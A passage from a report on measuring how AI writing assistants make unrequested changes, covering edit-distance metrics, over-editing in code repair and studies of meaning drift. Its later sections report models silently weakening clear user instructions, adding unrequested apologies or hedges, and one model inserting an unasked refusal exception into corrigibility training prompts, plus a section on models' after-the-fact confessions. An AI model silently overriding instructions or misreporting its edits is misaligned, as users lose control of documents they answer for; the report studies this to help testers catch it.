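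Another way to get a known answer is to damage a real document and ask the assistant to repair it. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) took Word files from the web, reset the formatting of one object, such as a table or a picture, to its defaults, and asked the assistant to restore the original formatting. It used only objects that had an exact match elsewhere in the same file, so the file always contained the answer.

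Ding and colleagues then had nine annotators attempt the edits before seeing the answers, which showed whether each instruction was clear and had only one reasonable result. They kept 280 of 312 candidates. A tester could do something similar with prose by changing one figure in a consistent report and asking the assistant to make it agree with the rest. Whoever labels an item should also have a colleague make the edit without seeing the labels. If the colleague changes a sentence marked as protected, the label or the request may need rewriting.

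When an assistant is allowed to reword a long document, labelling claims can be more practical than labelling sentences. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, added information from other languages to English Wikipedia articles. They used a language model to break the texts into *claims*, factual statements that each make sense alone, and counted separately how many old claims survived and how many new ones appeared. All three of their methods, which used Qwen3.5-27B, kept about 95% of the old claims and added 72% to 89% of the new ones.

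Counting claims before and after an edit shows whether information has disappeared, even if every sentence has changed. An edit that keeps 95% of the claims in a 400-claim article loses 20 of them. Counting claims does not penalise rewording that preserves the facts, so it is a poor choice for a witness statement or a negotiated contract, where the exact wording matters.

Many tests combine real and invented material. Wu and Wu based their hardest tasks on public financial, retail, procurement and environmental data, then invented the staff and approvals. This gave them large, realistic files with known answers. But the 50 tasks share only four sets of source material, so they are weaker evidence of how a product would handle an unfamiliar file than 50 tasks with separate sources would be.

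It makes sense for most testers to use synthetic documents to find out which kinds of update an assistant misses, and to check for the same failures in a smaller set of real documents from the kind of work the assistant will do.

### Settling doubtful cases in advance

Even with careful labelling, some cases will be open to argument. Suppose the housing report says that 95% of the tenants interviewed were satisfied with repairs, and later that "most tenants are satisfied with repairs". The later sentence looks like protected text because it doesn't mention the number of interviews. With 2,200 interviews, it was true, because 95% of 2,200 is 2,090, which is more than half of the association's 4,000 tenants. If the number of interviews changes to 800, there is evidence of only 760 satisfied tenants, or 19% of the total, so the sentence is a required update.

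Some new wordings are clearly acceptable, such as "Most respondents are satisfied", but two scorers could easily disagree about others, such as "Tenants are generally satisfied".

Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, proposes a way to settle such questions before anyone revises the text. In a *claim-preservation contract*, the author writes down what a document may claim, what it may not claim, how far the evidence goes, which qualifications must stay and which terms have fixed meanings. A contract for the housing report might look like this:

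| Element | Entry for the housing report |
|---|---|
| Authorised claim | Most respondents were satisfied with repairs. |
| Prohibited claim | Most tenants are satisfied with repairs. |
| Limit of the evidence | The survey covers one tenant in five and does not show what the others think. |
| Required qualification | The other 3,200 tenants did not take part. |
| Fixed terms | "Tenants" means all 4,000; "respondents" means the 800 who took part. |

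"Tenants are generally satisfied" now fails, because "tenants" means all 4,000, not just those who responded. An assistant that replaces "respondents" with "tenants" to avoid repetition also fails, even if the paragraph reads better.

Rudkin gives a similar example from research. An observational study may say that exposure to a programme "is associated with" lower non-participation, but not that exposure "reduces" it. If an editor shortens the paragraph by deleting the sentence explaining that exposure was not random, the author should reject the deletion. Rudkin ranks accuracy first, then the contract, then the publisher's requirements, then style. An author can still change the contract, but only deliberately, as a change to the argument.

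A list of authorised and prohibited claims is especially useful for broad requests. If a user asks an assistant to "improve this section", every sentence in the section is target text, but no particular sentence has to change. The scorer can then learn little from the labels about what would be wrong, but can still check the edited section against the list.

Rudkin proposed the contract for revising academic work, not for testing assistants, and reports no study of whether it improves manuscripts or helps reviewers agree. It also takes time to write, and its writer cannot foresee every sentence an assistant might produce.

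A tester also cannot list every correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got credit for 325 of the hard cases in *EditPropBench*, but only 30 of its sentences matched wording that the scoring program recognised. An LLM judge accepted the other 295 as correct paraphrases. It is therefore better to define a required update by a condition, such as "must not imply that a majority of tenants took part", than by a single expected sentence.

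Wu and Wu had similar trouble with strict answers. Their checker rejected a chart because its value was more precise than the rounded one in the answer key. It also rejected a note that correctly excluded four cancelled flights but did not use the expected phrase. Wu and Wu left the published scores unchanged and recommended applying any corrected checker to every system. Likewise, if a claim-preservation contract doesn't cover something in an output, the tester should add a ruling and rescore all the outputs, including those from assistants that have already passed.

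## Measuring unrequested changes in a single edit

Once the labels are fixed, the tester runs the assistant and aligns the document it returns with the original. The tester then computes the diff, removes the changes that the request allowed, and counts and classifies the rest.

### From two versions to a list of changes

The tester should align the versions by pairing each sentence with its counterpart, then compare each pair word by word. Many diff programs compare line by line instead, and plain text often stores a whole paragraph as one line, so a single new comma can make the paragraph look entirely rewritten. If the assistant split a sentence in two, the tester should pair both halves with the original sentence. Moved paragraphs should be recorded separately, because most diffs show a move as a deletion and an insertion, which makes 100 moved words look like 200 changed ones.

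Suppose clause 4 of the supply contract reads, "The Supplier shall deliver the Goods within 30 days of the order." The user asks for 45 days, and the assistant returns, "The Supplier must deliver the Goods within 45 days of receiving the order." The diff has three entries:

| Change | Requested? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "30" becomes "45" | Yes | The change the user wanted |
| "shall" becomes "must" | No | Probably none, but clause 4 may no longer match the other clauses |
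| "receiving" added | No | The delivery period starts later if the order takes time to arrive |

Although the whole sentence is target text, only the first change comes off the list. In protected text, every change stays on it.

A tester can classify the remaining changes in several ways. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) sorts grammatical errors by whether a word is missing, wrong or unnecessary, which corresponds to insertions, replacements and deletions in a diff. ERRANT, a program for analysing grammar corrections, has 25 finer categories, such as determiners and punctuation. These categories help a tester describe an assistant's habits, but are little help in judging how harmful a change is. ERRANT would classify "receiving" like any other inserted word. The tester therefore also needs to mark any change to a figure, name, date, obligation or qualification.

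### Edit distance and excess edit distance

A list of changes is useful for one document, but comparing assistants over hundreds of documents requires a number. Edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the other. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the longer version gives the *normalised edit distance*, which ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no tokens in common.

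A correct edit also has a distance above zero, because something had to change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, therefore subtract the distance of the smallest correct edit:

*Excess edit distance = distance from input to output − distance from input to smallest correct edit*

For example, suppose a document has 2,000 tokens, the fix requires replacing 6 of them, and the assistant replaces 180, including those 6.

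- The smallest correct edit has a distance of 6 ÷ 2,000 = 0.003.
- The assistant's edit has a distance of 180 ÷ 2,000 = 0.090.
- The excess is 0.090 − 0.003 = 0.087, or 174 tokens.

The score does not measure whether the assistant made the right changes. If it had missed the fix and replaced 180 other tokens, the excess would still be 0.087. If it had returned the document untouched, the excess would be −0.003, which looks better than the 0 for a perfect edit. A tester should calculate the excess only for outputs that contain the requested change, and report separately how many outputs do.

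In a long document, a serious error can also have a tiny excess, lower than that of a harmless rewording. Suppose the supply contract has 20,000 tokens, and an assistant changes the delivery period correctly but also changes the buyer's payment term in clause 9 from 30 days to 45. That is one wrong token, so the excess is 1 ÷ 20,000, or 0.00005. A second assistant makes the same correct change to the delivery period, and its only unrequested change is a harmless rewording of clause 4 that alters 20 tokens. Its excess is 0.001, which is 20 times as high.

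Counting the protected sentences each assistant changed reveals the difference, because the first changed one and the second changed none. The tester should list the changed sentences and report their number rather than their share of all protected sentences, because one out of the several hundred in a long contract is a share almost as easy to overlook as 0.00005.

### Measuring over-editing in code

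Zhu and colleagues used this score in the most controlled study of over-editing so far. They studied code because automated tests can check whether a repair works, and because they could plant a bug in a correct program and know the smallest fix in advance.

They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems with solutions and tests. They added one or two small bugs to each correct solution, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or reversing a sort order. They kept a function only if the bugs made it fail its tests. Undoing the bugs was then the smallest known fix. Half of the fixes changed a single token, and none changed more than two lines.

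For each model, they measured the share of repairs that passed the tests and the mean excess edit distance of the repairs that passed. They also measured *cognitive complexity*, a score for how hard a program's branches and loops are to follow. Excess edit distance closely matched experienced developers' views of which repairs were easier to review.

One function needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code for handling missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix, so a benchmark based only on test results would have scored them equally.

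Zhu and colleagues then tested whether asking for restraint would help. The plain request ended, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other added, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They ran both requests in 50 settings, each a model with reasoning either on or off.

The mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in every setting. The share of correct repairs rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, and added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. The table shows six of the models with reasoning on. All of them have successors.

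| Model | Correct repairs, plain request | Correct repairs, asked to preserve | Excess, plain request | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.395 | 0.226 |

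The average function had 110 tokens, so a mean excess of 0.195 amounts to more than 20 unnecessary token changes in a function that usually needed one or two. The word "complete" in the request may have led some models to add code, and a user who wrote only "fix this bug" might see smaller edits. But both versions of the request contained "complete", so the word does not explain the difference between their results.

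Stricter wording reduced the excess further in Qwen3-14B, a small model with publicly available weights. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the added clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The three-line limit produced slightly fewer correct repairs than the other preservation requests, but no fewer than the plain request.

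Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the extra changes in 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Many repairs fell into more than one category. About 64% added checks or fallbacks that the task didn't need, and 63% replaced the existing solution with a different one instead of correcting it. In 35%, the repair changed what the function returned or what else it did, and 24% added features, such as labels on a chart.

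### Reasoning, model size and training

Reasoning had mixed effects on the size of edits. With the plain request, it slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models compared, though not for Claude Opus 4.7. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs noticeably more complex. For GPT-5.4, the effect depended on the request. Reasoning raised its excess from 0.33 to 0.39 under the plain request, but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.23 when the user asked it to preserve the code.

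Larger models weren't consistently more careful either. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Reasoning and size can each improve or worsen the result, so a tester should rerun the test after changing a model or its settings.

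The researchers also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make fewer unrequested changes. They compared four methods, three of which trained the model on a fixed set of repairs. In the fourth, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempted each repair 16 times and received a score for each attempt. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a working one scored 0.1 minus its excess edit distance. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failed one.

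They tested the trained models on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 new kinds, then checked whether the models could still write code in general. Before training, the model had scored 32.6% on the general coding test.

| Training method | Correct repairs, familiar bugs | Correct repairs, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the known smallest fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
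| Imitating the smallest of its own working fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Learning to prefer its smallest working fix to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated the known fixes did very well on familiar bugs, but it had mostly learned to undo those particular bugs. On new bugs, only 46% of its repairs worked, and its tiny amount of excess editing was measured only on those repairs. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of correct repairs and small edits, with no loss of general coding ability.

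When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing the tests, reinforcement learning produced an excess of 0.189 on new bugs, almost four times as high as under the other scoring rule. Training a model only on whether its code works gives it no reason to leave the rest of the code unchanged.

The trained model also made smaller edits to real bugs in Java, a language it had not seen in this training. Its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its success rate stayed at only about 7%. These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, but they suggest that developers can train models out of over-editing, at least in code.

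### What carries over to prose

Testers can also plant errors in correct prose, such as a misspelling or an altered figure. The smallest fix reverses only those errors, and any further change is excess, as it is in code.

Prose has no tests to run, however, so the tester needs another way to check whether the edit worked. The program can check a spelling correction by looking for the correct word, but anything less definite needs a condition like the ones for the housing report.

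Many requests also have no single smallest fix. Someone asked to shorten "The committee reached a decision to close the library" might write "The committee decided to close the library" or "The committee will close the library". A tester can ask several people to make the edit with as few changes as possible, and use the acceptable version closest to the original as the baseline. For a request like "improve this section", even this baseline is arbitrary, so it makes more sense to count changes outside the section and judge the section itself by other means.

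A score for how many phrases two texts share is an unreliable substitute for edit distance, because it can rate the larger of two edits as the smaller. Zhu and colleagues found this with CodeBLEU, a score of this kind for code. In one case, o4-mini fixed the bug and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored GPT-4.1's version as the smaller change, because scattered renaming breaks up many shared phrases, while a rewrite in one place can leave long stretches intact. The same could happen in a report if one assistant replaced a term throughout and another rewrote a page.

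There is less evidence on whether asking an assistant to preserve the original text works as well for prose as for code. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found large changes of meaning in student essays even when they asked models for minimal or grammar-only edits. But they also gave the models an expert's comments on how to improve each essay, which may have caused some of those changes.

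Research on grammar correction measures unneeded edits separately from missed corrections by comparing a model's edits with those of human annotators. *Precision* is the share of the model's edits that match the annotators', and *recall* is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model makes. Low precision usually means over-correction, although some unmatched edits may be valid alternatives.

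In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models on essays by English learners. They asked the models first to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, then to make minimal edits with no paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose from 58% to 70%, but its recall fell from 51% to 31%. Across the models, recall fell by 6 to 22 percentage points. Asking models to preserve the original code had slightly increased the number of correct repairs, but here the request for minimal edits made them miss many errors they would otherwise have corrected. A tester who tries such an instruction should therefore count missed corrections as well as unrequested changes.

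Adding examples of corrected sentences recovered some of the lost recall in six of the seven models. With further changes to the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82% precision on a separate test set, compared with 53% for the plain request. The changed prompt included a list, refined over many trials, of what to correct and what to leave alone, and each request contained 15 sentences.

As Karpo and Chernodub increased the number of sentences in a request from one to 120, the share of sentences left untouched rose from 34% to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 44% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. Precision generally rose and recall fell. They suspect that the models' attention is spread more thinly over longer inputs, but did not test this.

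These sentences were unrelated and in random order, so the results may differ for a continuous document. Still, a tester who gives an assistant one sentence at a time could overestimate both how much it would change in a full report and how many errors it would catch. The test should use documents of the length that people will submit.

### Giving the assistant nothing to fix

The simplest test of restraint is to give the assistant a text with no errors and ask it to correct any it finds. The assistant should return the text unchanged, so the tester does not have to work out which edits the request allowed. This test suits prose particularly well because the tester does not have to choose between several acceptable fixes.

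*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included such a test in a benchmark of professional Chinese writing about law, medicine, finance and current affairs. Other paragraphs in the benchmark contained planted errors of language, fact or both. The prompts told the models to change only clear errors and not to add or delete words just to improve fluency.

The table shows edits per 100 characters in the error-free paragraphs, where the correct number is zero. Kai and colleagues tried a single prompt, two methods that let the model search the web for evidence, and an *agent* that listed possible problems before working through them. One search method corrected language and facts together, and the other did so in separate passes.

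| Model | Single prompt | Search, one pass | Search, two passes | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Paragraphs in the benchmark averaged about 466 characters. DeepSeek-V3.2 made about two unnecessary edits per clean paragraph with a single prompt, and more than five with two search passes. GLM-4.7, working as an agent, made fewer than one per clean paragraph.

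With a single prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.68 edits per 100 characters in paragraphs with planted errors, which needed 0.72, and 0.46 in paragraphs that needed none. The model seems to have been biased towards finding errors. Kai and colleagues report that the models often justified such unnecessary edits with vague reasons like "more formal".

They attribute the agent's restraint to the requirement that it list specific tasks before editing. The agent also had a tool that rejected edits it could not place exactly, which may also have contributed. With Qwen3-235B, however, the agent made far more unnecessary edits than the single prompt did.

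English grammar correction shows a similar pattern. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested small models on three English sets with different numbers of errors. Gemma-2-9B's precision was 73% on the set that needed the most corrections, 58% on the middle one and 29% on the cleanest. A test using only error-filled text would therefore have greatly overstated the model's precision on a nearly finished manuscript.

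Goto and colleagues tried to reduce over-correction by generating eight corrections of each sentence and keeping only the edits that recurred. On the cleanest set, they kept an edit only if it appeared in all eight. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision from 20% to 38% but lowered its recall from 62% to 33%. At 38% precision, most of the edits that Llama made every time still did not match the annotators' corrections. Running a test several times shows which unrequested changes a model makes consistently, but not whether those changes are correct.

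Two people should proofread the clean text before the test, because one person may miss an error that the assistant then finds. If the assistant still finds an error, the tester should correct the text and run the test again. The results should include both the number of edits and the share of documents returned unchanged, since 20 edits across 20 documents would be a different problem from 20 in one.

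An assistant that never edits anything would get a perfect score. The tester should therefore also give the assistant a copy of the same text with planted errors, and report the two results together.

### Formatted files

In a formatted file, an assistant can leave every word unchanged and still damage the document, for example by restyling all the headings when the user asked about only one. A plain-text diff would not show this, so the tester also has to compare the formatting of each object.

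In WordInferBench, assistants restore the formatting of one object in a Word file, and the requested change is scored separately from the rest of the file. Ding and colleagues tested six systems on all 280 tasks, each in three versions. The request listed every formatting change, named another object whose formatting the assistant should copy, or left the assistant to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. The first three columns of results show how often the assistant got every requested change right. The last column shows how often the checker found no difference in any other object, averaged over the three versions.

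| System | Changes listed | Object to copy named | Assistant infers changes | Everything else preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 85.1% |

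GPT-5.5 made the requested changes more often than GLM 5.2 on average, but it altered something else in 37% of the files, compared with 10% for GLM 5.2. Common unrequested changes included altered text and formatting that spread to unrelated objects. The GPT models ran in Codex, Kimi K2.6 in its own tool and the others in Claude Code, so the harness may account for some of the difference.

An assistant can also get a high preservation score by changing very little. A user needs a file that passes both the requested-change check and the preservation check, and the separate averages do not give the share of files that do. For Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 60.2% on the requested changes, that share must lie between 50.8% and 60.2%. For GPT-5.5, it could be from 4.2% to 41.5%. A tester who scores the two separately should therefore also report how many files passed both.

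Comparing screenshots is unreliable. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a checklist of 81 properties and images of the pages before and after a formatting change, then asked which properties had changed. The model found only 35% of the changes, often missing differences in line spacing and font. A program can check all 81 properties by reading them from the file.

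## Detecting changes of meaning and voice

The size of a diff is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. In a contract that says "The Supplier must replace faulty Goods within 10 days," changing "must" to "should" may turn a duty into a recommendation. Dropping "not" from "The Supplier is not liable for damage caused by misuse" makes the Supplier liable for that damage. Changing "by 1 March" to "around 1 March" leaves the buyer without a firm deadline.

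A large diff, on the other hand, may do no harm. Rewording a clause as "If the Goods are faulty, the Supplier has 10 days in which it must provide replacements" changes its structure and many of its words, but the supplier's duty is the same.

Abdulhai and colleagues give an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to correct the grammar and given an expert's comments on the essay, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". This reversed the student's comparison, which now contradicts the conclusion that America is not ready. The new sentence reads smoothly, so someone skimming the revision could easily miss the change.

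### Listing what the text commits to

To catch such changes, a tester can go through the document before the assistant edits it and list what it commits its author to. The list should cover claims, numbers (including dates), obligations and hedges. An obligation is a statement of who must, may or must not do something, with any condition or exception. A hedge is a word that limits how certain a claim is, such as "suggests", "about" or "perhaps".

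For example, a user asks an assistant to shorten this passage: "The Supplier must replace faulty Goods within 10 days. It is not liable for damage caused by misuse. Tests suggest that the coating lasts about five years." The assistant returns: "The Supplier aims to replace faulty Goods within 10 days and is not liable for misuse. Tests show that the coating lasts five years."

| Item on the list | In the edited version | Result |
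|---|---|---|
| Obligation: the Supplier must replace faulty Goods | "aims to replace" | Changed: no longer a duty |
| Number: 10 days | "within 10 days" | Kept |
| Exception: no liability for damage caused by misuse | "not liable for misuse" | Kept in fewer words |
| Hedges: "suggest" and "about" | "show", with no "about" | Changed: an estimate became a finding |

The tester then checks the edited version for commitments that the original did not contain. Without this second check, an invented guarantee would pass because it is not on the list. If the request changes an item, the list should also give the new value.

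Counting how many claims survive, as Martin and Van Durme did with Wikipedia articles, is not enough here. The claim about the coating survives, but it is now stronger than the evidence supports.

In a long document, a program can check the numbers and dates and flag any sentence that gained or lost a word such as "must", "may", "not", "unless" or "only". It will miss some changes, such as "the Supplier refuses to pay" becoming "the Supplier agrees to pay", and flag some harmless ones. An LLM judge can check the remaining items, but it should take them one at a time and quote the passage that supports each answer so that a person can verify it quickly. If the judge is only asked whether two chapters "mean the same", the person has no quotation to check.

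*Steering While It Speaks* (2026) describes a similar check in daily use. An assistant called Alicia prepared alternative versions of parts of a spoken morning briefing, and each alternative had to keep the claims and caveats of the part it replaced. Alicia generated 392 candidates to get 163 usable ones. Across first attempts and repairs, the checks flagged 64 lost negations and 86 unsupported additions. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, but lost negations seem common enough to deserve their own check.

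### AlShikh's study of silent overrides

An assistant can also change the meaning of the user's instruction. A user might dictate a strict payment term and receive a milder one without being told of the change. The largest test of this so far, *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026), gave 15 models 145 business prompts each, for 2,175 runs. The prompts covered 12 business areas and included drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy and updating an internal programming interface.

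Every instruction was clear and lawful. A model passed if it wrote what the user asked for, or if it kept any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. It failed if it weakened or altered the instruction without saying so, which AlShikh calls a *silent override*.

| Model | Silent overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 | 29.7% |
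| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 of 145 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 of 145 | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models combined | 71 of 1,595 | 4.5% |

The 13 models from other companies averaged 5.8%. Excluding missing outputs, the two Claude rates rise to 46.3% and 35.8%. Every model received the same prompts, so AlShikh could compare them prompt by prompt. A difference as large as the one between Claude and Gemini 4 Neon, the nearest competitor, would arise by chance less than once in 700 million tries.

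The gap was widest in four areas:

| Business area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Personnel ("Deep HR") | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

If the 12 areas were about equal in size, the Claude models averaged only about 21% in the other eight. A company that uses Claude for product descriptions would probably see less than the headline rate, while a law firm might see more. Each area had only about a dozen prompts, so the figures for single areas are rough.

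The ranking also needs an independent check. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells businesses an AI platform built on its own Palmyra models and competes with Anthropic for customers. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but other researchers have had little time to repeat the study, which appeared on 2 December 2026. The study ran each prompt only once per model, so it cannot show whether a model overrides the same instruction every time. In Davineni's tests, the failures varied from run to run.

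The rates also depend on what counts as an override. Suppose a user asks for a rule that staff must return laptops on their last day, and the model adds "subject to applicable law". A lawyer may consider the phrase redundant because the law applies anyway, but a strict scorer would count it as a new condition.

Most of these prompts ask for new text that sets terms, rather than for changes to an existing document. A new draft has no original to compare it with, so the tester must check it against the instruction. In a revision, a diff would at least show the user that the wording had changed. The models may also behave differently when the strict term is already in the file. A tester could find out by putting the same terms into finished contracts and asking first for a spelling check, then for a plainer version.

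### What a model's confession shows

AlShikh also challenged 65 of Claude's overrides over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of cases, Claude explicitly said it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

Those answers are weak evidence of why the overrides happened. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". A model writes its explanation after the user has accused it, so it may just be agreeing. A tester could measure this tendency by making the same accusation about drafts that followed the instruction exactly. If the model often confesses in those cases too, its other confessions are weak evidence.

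A confession can still help the tester find *what* changed. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes an experiment on training a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. While writing the prompts for the training documents, Claude Opus 5.5 added an exception that let a model refuse to make a change itself if it found the change "abhorrent". The technique then failed on exactly the behaviour the exception allowed.

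When Lundqvist pressed Claude, it replied that it had added the clause and that "it was not your request". It also said that the notes and transcript recorded no reason. Lundqvist could check the first statement against the record, but nothing there could confirm the cause Claude then guessed at. This is one user's account, which he calls highly anecdotal, but a list of the instruction's terms would have exposed the extra exception before the experiment ran.

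Counting refusals would not expose such changes, because a model that returns a softened policy has not refused anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", which is compatible with AlShikh's results. A low refusal rate could even hide the problem if a model that once declined a task now returns a milder version of what was requested.

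### Changes that depend on the conversation

The low average for the other 13 models does not mean they always follow instructions. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) tested what happens when a user asks for a letter or announcement after a conversation that has favoured one decision. Of the 197 documents the models delivered, 71 (36%) contained changes nobody had requested.

A DeepSeek model would have scored highly on a test of compliance because it delivered a document in 44 of 45 runs, but 29 of those documents contained unrequested changes. The model added an apology, self-blame or conciliatory wording to 28 of them, and in the other it made a concession that partly restored the position favoured earlier. It altered 28 of 29 letters about rehiring someone but only one of 15 announcements closing a role, so a tester who used only the announcements would have found almost nothing wrong.

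A Gemini model altered 7 of 15 letters in the condition where the user had earlier hesitated, sometimes presenting the decision as provisional, but only 1 of 29 in the other two conditions. A GPT model delivered all 45 documents and altered nine, making conciliatory changes in five and substantive changes in four.

The recipient of a business letter may read an apology as an admission of fault, so the list of commitments should include what the author does *not* concede. Testers should also repeat some requests after a realistic conversation, with the user deciding to apologise in some runs and not to in others, since a prompt sent on its own cannot reveal this kind of change.

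### Whether an assistant should soften a lawful instruction

A lawful instruction can still be harsh or unwise, and people disagree about what an assistant should do with one. The main argument for softening it is that it may affect people outside the conversation, such as the employees covered by a personnel policy or the patients affected by a clinic's rules. The user may also be in a hurry and not have noticed how severe a term is. A good human drafter would often suggest a gentler one.

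A drafter can suggest a gentler term and let the client reject it. Making the change silently takes that decision away from the client, who will have to answer for the document.

Softer wording may not even protect the people it seems to favour. Suppose a manager asks for a rule that staff who miss two shifts without notice lose their monthly bonus, and the assistant writes that they "may lose their bonus at the manager's discretion". The manager could then punish one employee and excuse another for the same conduct.

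The assistant can instead write the rule as requested and raise its concern in the reply: "This rule has no exception for medical emergencies. Would you like to add one?" The employees may get a better rule, and the manager still decides. If the assistant is unwilling to write a term, it can openly decline that part and draft the rest.

A separate note works only if someone reads it. Some companies send an assistant's drafts straight into another program, which may discard everything except the document. People who see the notes may stop reading them if every draft comes with five warnings. These are good reasons to keep notes short and to make the harness pass them to a person, but a change made without a note would be even harder to notice.

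Disputes over Claude in November 2026 show how hidden limits can damage trust. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports complaints that Claude was undermining users' work, especially in machine-learning research. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to excessive caution. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when users ask for them, but said the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training.

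Breunig traces much of the suspicion to an earlier model, Fable 5. Anthropic had written that certain safeguards on AI development "will not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective, but it withdrew that policy after criticism. Users who know that a company once hid such limits have less reason to accept that a later change was a mistake, though these events do not explain AlShikh's results, which concern business drafting.

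Telling the model not to soften anything may help, but testers should check whether it does. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied conflicts between a model's training and its task of staying faithful to a document. It sorts the resulting changes by visibility, from openly disclosed to invisible. In one example, GPT-4o described "a purportedly large-scale collaboration" that "claims" to have confirmed that nuclear energy is essential for addressing climate change. GPT-4o added this doubt even though the prompt included an instruction meant to prevent such changes.

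The paper blames alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe, for teaching priorities that can override the user's instruction. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond better to such a prompt. A tester can run every item with and without a sentence such as "Do not add conditions, exceptions or hedges", and sort the results into these outcomes:

- The assistant followed the instruction.
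- It followed the instruction and raised a concern separately.
- It changed the instruction and told the user.
- It changed the instruction silently.
- It openly declined all or part of the task.

A single pass rate would hide the difference between an assistant that openly declines and one that rewrites the terms. Users can work around an open refusal, but they may sign a document whose terms the assistant has changed.

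### How model revisions differ from human ones

Meaning can also change across a whole text without any one sentence being obviously wrong. To measure this, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays for and against self-driving cars. The students wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so that they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

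They asked the models for five kinds of revision, from grammar corrections to expansion. They turned each essay into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. The shift was largest for GPT-5 mini and smallest for Claude Haiku.

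An embedding reflects style and vocabulary as well as meaning, so a large movement does not prove that an argument changed. A tester has to read the essays to find out. In one introduction, a student listed four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect and will need development and regulation. The revision kept the student's conclusion but dropped the point that other parts of the economy might lose money.

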